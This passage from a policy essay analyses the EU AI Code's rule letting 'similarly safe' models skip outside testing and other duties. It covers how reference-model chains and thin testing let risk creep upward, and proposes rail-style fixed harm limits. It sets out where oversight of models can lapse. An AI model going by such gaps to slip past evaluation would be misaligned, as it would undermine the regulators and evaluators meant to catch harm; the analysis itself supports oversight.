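- **Known differences:** The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and it has no other reason to believe that the risk has increased.

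The benchmarks compare what the models can do, not how often they do harm. Suppose two models score equally on tests of knowledge about dangerous pathogens, but the reference model helps with 2% of dangerous requests and the new model with 10%. The new model still meets the benchmark condition. The condition on known differences should disqualify it, but only if the company has measured refusals or has some reason to expect a change. For behaviour, the EU rule is therefore close to a "no detected harm" rule, because a company that tests less is less likely to find a disqualifying difference.

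The Code also requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and missing information. Unlike a wider non-inferiority margin, a wider safety margin makes it harder for a model to qualify. Suppose both models score 60% on a benchmark of 400 questions but get different results on a fifth of them. The confidence interval then includes a rise of up to 4.4 points. A cautious company would require the new model to score about 4 points lower than the reference, or would use a larger test. Excluding a rise of one point would take about 21,000 questions, which few light-weight benchmarks have. The Code lets the company decide how wide a margin is sufficient.

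### The duties that fall away

For a similarly safe model, the European Commission lets the company skip several duties:

- arranging tests by independent outside evaluators before release
- giving outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards
- sending the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk that the company has identified
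- publishing a summary of the report

METR's template would also let the company run lighter tests of its own, although it would still monitor the model for unexpected abilities and fully assess any risk for which the model didn't qualify. The company must still send the AI Office a report on the new model, explaining how both models meet their conditions.

The loss of outside testing is the most worrying of these reductions. Outsiders reported GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals to OpenAI. A much less capable model could lose refusals in the same way, and if it qualified as similarly safe, there might be no outside evaluator to notice the loss.

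A reference model can lose its status, for example if people discover an easy way around its safeguards. The company then has six months to find another safe reference or do the work it skipped for the newer model. This is a long time, since a developer can release several new models in six months. But the six months apply only to the skipped duties. Under other parts of the Code, the company must still revise its report within a reasonable time if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. It must also restrict or withdraw a model as necessary if the risk has become unacceptable.

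### Whether the EU rule prevents chains

Requiring the reference to have had a full assessment should prevent most biocreep. Suppose model A has had a full assessment and model B qualifies as similarly safe. B has skipped parts of the assessment, so it can't be the reference for model C. The company has to compare C with A, which then serves as a fixed reference, or with another fully assessed model.

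A company could dispute this reading by arguing that B completed every step the Code required, since the Code excuses B from outside testing. The six-month rule counts against this argument because it refers to "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment that a model like B may later have to complete. A sentence explicitly barring similarly safe models from becoming references would settle the matter.

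The standard can still move from one full assessment to the next. If a company finds a more capable model's risks acceptable, that model can become the reference for later ones. Only the company's own tiers and safeguards limit how far the standard can move, so the protection depends on how well the company chose them. The Code requires the company to justify its tiers and to record how and why it changes its framework, so the AI Office can at least see when the company loosens the standard.

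The exception for models released before the Code lets a company use a reference that never had a full assessment. The experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models the rules cover, and all three were already on the market. If one of these models had an undiscovered fault, a newer model could share it and still qualify. The exception can't produce an endless chain, because no new model can join the group released before the Code. It will matter less as new models overtake those of 2025, though it could remain useful for small, cheap models.

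### Enforcement so far

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the law behind it is now enforceable. The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

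Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that access to documents won't be enough. Companies still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. To apply the rule for similarly safe models, for example, a company has to decide what "negligible", "material" and "sufficiently wide" mean. An obvious improvement would be to make each company write down its numbers for these terms, and its reasons, before it runs the benchmarks.

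Checking these claims also takes skilled staff. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the chapter's drafting had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

Outsiders can't easily learn how often companies use the rule, because companies send their justification to the AI Office and don't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe model. Google used reasoning with much the same structure for Gemini 3.8 Flash, relying on its assessment of 3.7 Flash, but the model card presents that reasoning as part of Google's own framework.

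### Two rules from rail safety

Railway engineers have long used both a relative rule and a fixed limit, and the European standard EN 50126 gives both as examples of how to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under the French principle, called GAME or GAMAB, a new rail system must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing systems. The German principle of minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) limits the risk to each individual. It starts from the death rate among children of about 5 to 15, the age group with the lowest rate, which the standard puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. It assumes that a person may face risks from about 20 technical systems, so each system may add at most a twentieth of that rate, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

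These rules can disagree in the same way as the rules for models. Suppose regular passengers on a new metro face a risk of death of 5 in a million a year. The metro meets the MEM limit of 10 in a million but fails the French rule if existing metros have a risk of 2 in a million. If existing metros had a risk of 20 in a million, a new metro with the same risk would pass the French rule and fail MEM.

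The word "overall" in the French rule lets engineers offset slightly worse doors with better brakes. That is fair to passengers, who face both risks. It would be less fair for an AI company to offset a model's greater help with cyberattacks with better medical advice, because the victims of the attacks are not the people who benefit from the advice.

MEM measures risk per person per year, so a passenger who travels more often uses more of the permitted risk. An AI limit of this kind would become stricter as people used chatbots more, unlike a limit on the share of harmful responses. But it wouldn't limit total harm, just as a rail system with ten times as many passengers could cause ten times as many deaths without raising any one passenger's risk.

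EU rail law is also stricter than the AI code about old comparators. A 2013 regulation on assessing the risks of railway changes requires a reference system to have a record of acceptable safety in use and to still qualify for approval today, so engineers can't justify a new design by comparing it to an old one that regulators would now reject. A similar requirement in the AI code would close most of the gap left by its exception for older models.

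### Models that are already available elsewhere

Some developers' rules compare a model with what other companies or the public already have. The argument for this is that only marginal risk matters, meaning the extra harm this particular release causes. If criminals can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, holding back a new one prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits.

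The EU's code accepts this argument in the case of model theft. A company normally has to protect its models from thieves, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would usually gain little by stealing the weaker model. The exemption is less convincing if the model is weaker in general but better at something dangerous, and the code doesn't specify which capabilities count.

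OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies the argument to safeguards. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the release and the lack of comparable safeguards, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but how far it may relax its safeguards still depends on how weak that developer's safeguards are.

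This argument is strongest for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them. A rival's online service is a much weaker justification, because the rival might fix its safeguards the next week. The model OpenAI had released with weaker protection would then be the main danger.

The baseline in this comparison also moves. Suppose 12 developers release models one after another, each model helps attackers 10% more than the best one already available, and each developer considers 10% immaterial. The last model helps attackers about 3.1 times as much as the original baseline. This is biocreep between companies, and a company that compares its model only with the latest rival won't detect it.

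OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with EU and Californian rules, uses both moving and frozen baselines. A model is in the lowest tier for chemical and biological risk if it offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or only minor help to experts. Public information and search engines keep improving, so later models can be more helpful to attackers and still be in this tier. The next tier compares the help a model gives novices with the help available from 2021 tools, before ChatGPT existed. All 12 releases in the example would be compared with that same 2021 baseline.

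A frozen baseline also becomes less informative as public tools improve. Novices can now get far more help from these tools than they could in 2021, so a comparison with 2021 doesn't show how much a new model adds to the present danger. Developers could report both a comparison with the frozen baseline, which would show how far the danger has risen in total, and one with current public tools, which would show how much of the rise comes from the new model.

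### Combining the two rules

A company doesn't have to choose between a relative gate and a fixed limit. It can require a candidate to be below the limit and also not materially worse than an anchor model. If $L$ is the limit and $M$ is the margin, the candidate's harm rate must satisfy

$$p_{\text{new}} < \min\,(L,\; p_{\text{anchor}} + M)$$

With a fixed limit of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, an anchor with a harm rate of 1.1% gives a ceiling of 1.6%. An anchor with a rate of 6% gives a ceiling of 2%, because the fixed limit is stricter than the anchor's rate plus the margin. The ceiling falls as the company releases safer models and makes them the new anchor, but it never rises above 2%. If a model has a new ability and no suitable anchor, only the fixed limit applies.

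The comparison and the fixed limit each protect against some failures of the other. If an old anchor has become easy to manipulate, an unsafe candidate could pass the comparison but would still fail the limit. If the judge begins to miss half of all harmful responses, a candidate's true harmful-response rate of 3% would appear to be 1.5%, and the candidate could pass the limit. But an anchor's true rate of 1.1% would also appear to be lower, at 0.55%, so the candidate would still clearly fail the comparison.

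Adding a fixed limit to the comparison with the anchor takes little extra work, because the comparison already measures the candidate's harm rate. With 8,400 prompts and a limit of 2%, a candidate with a true rate of 1.1% is almost certain to pass, but one with a true rate of 1.8% would pass only about 28% of the time, because the upper end of its confidence interval has to be below the limit. OpenAI applies the same burden of proof to its capability tiers when it treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule that out.

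The company can account for growth by deriving the limit from the total harm it is willing to risk. If it accepts at most 10,000 harmful responses a month, the limit is 20 per million at 500 million monthly conversations and 10 per million at a billion. It should also lower the limit if a new model's harmful responses are likely to do more damage.

The combined rule needs an exception when the model in use is already above the limit. Suppose that model has a harm rate of 6% and the candidate's is 4%. Blocking the candidate would leave users with the more dangerous model. If the company can't withdraw the old model at once, it should be able to replace it temporarily with the candidate, provided a superiority test shows that the candidate is safer. The company should also restrict the riskiest uses, set a deadline for getting below 2%, and never use the 4% model as an anchor.
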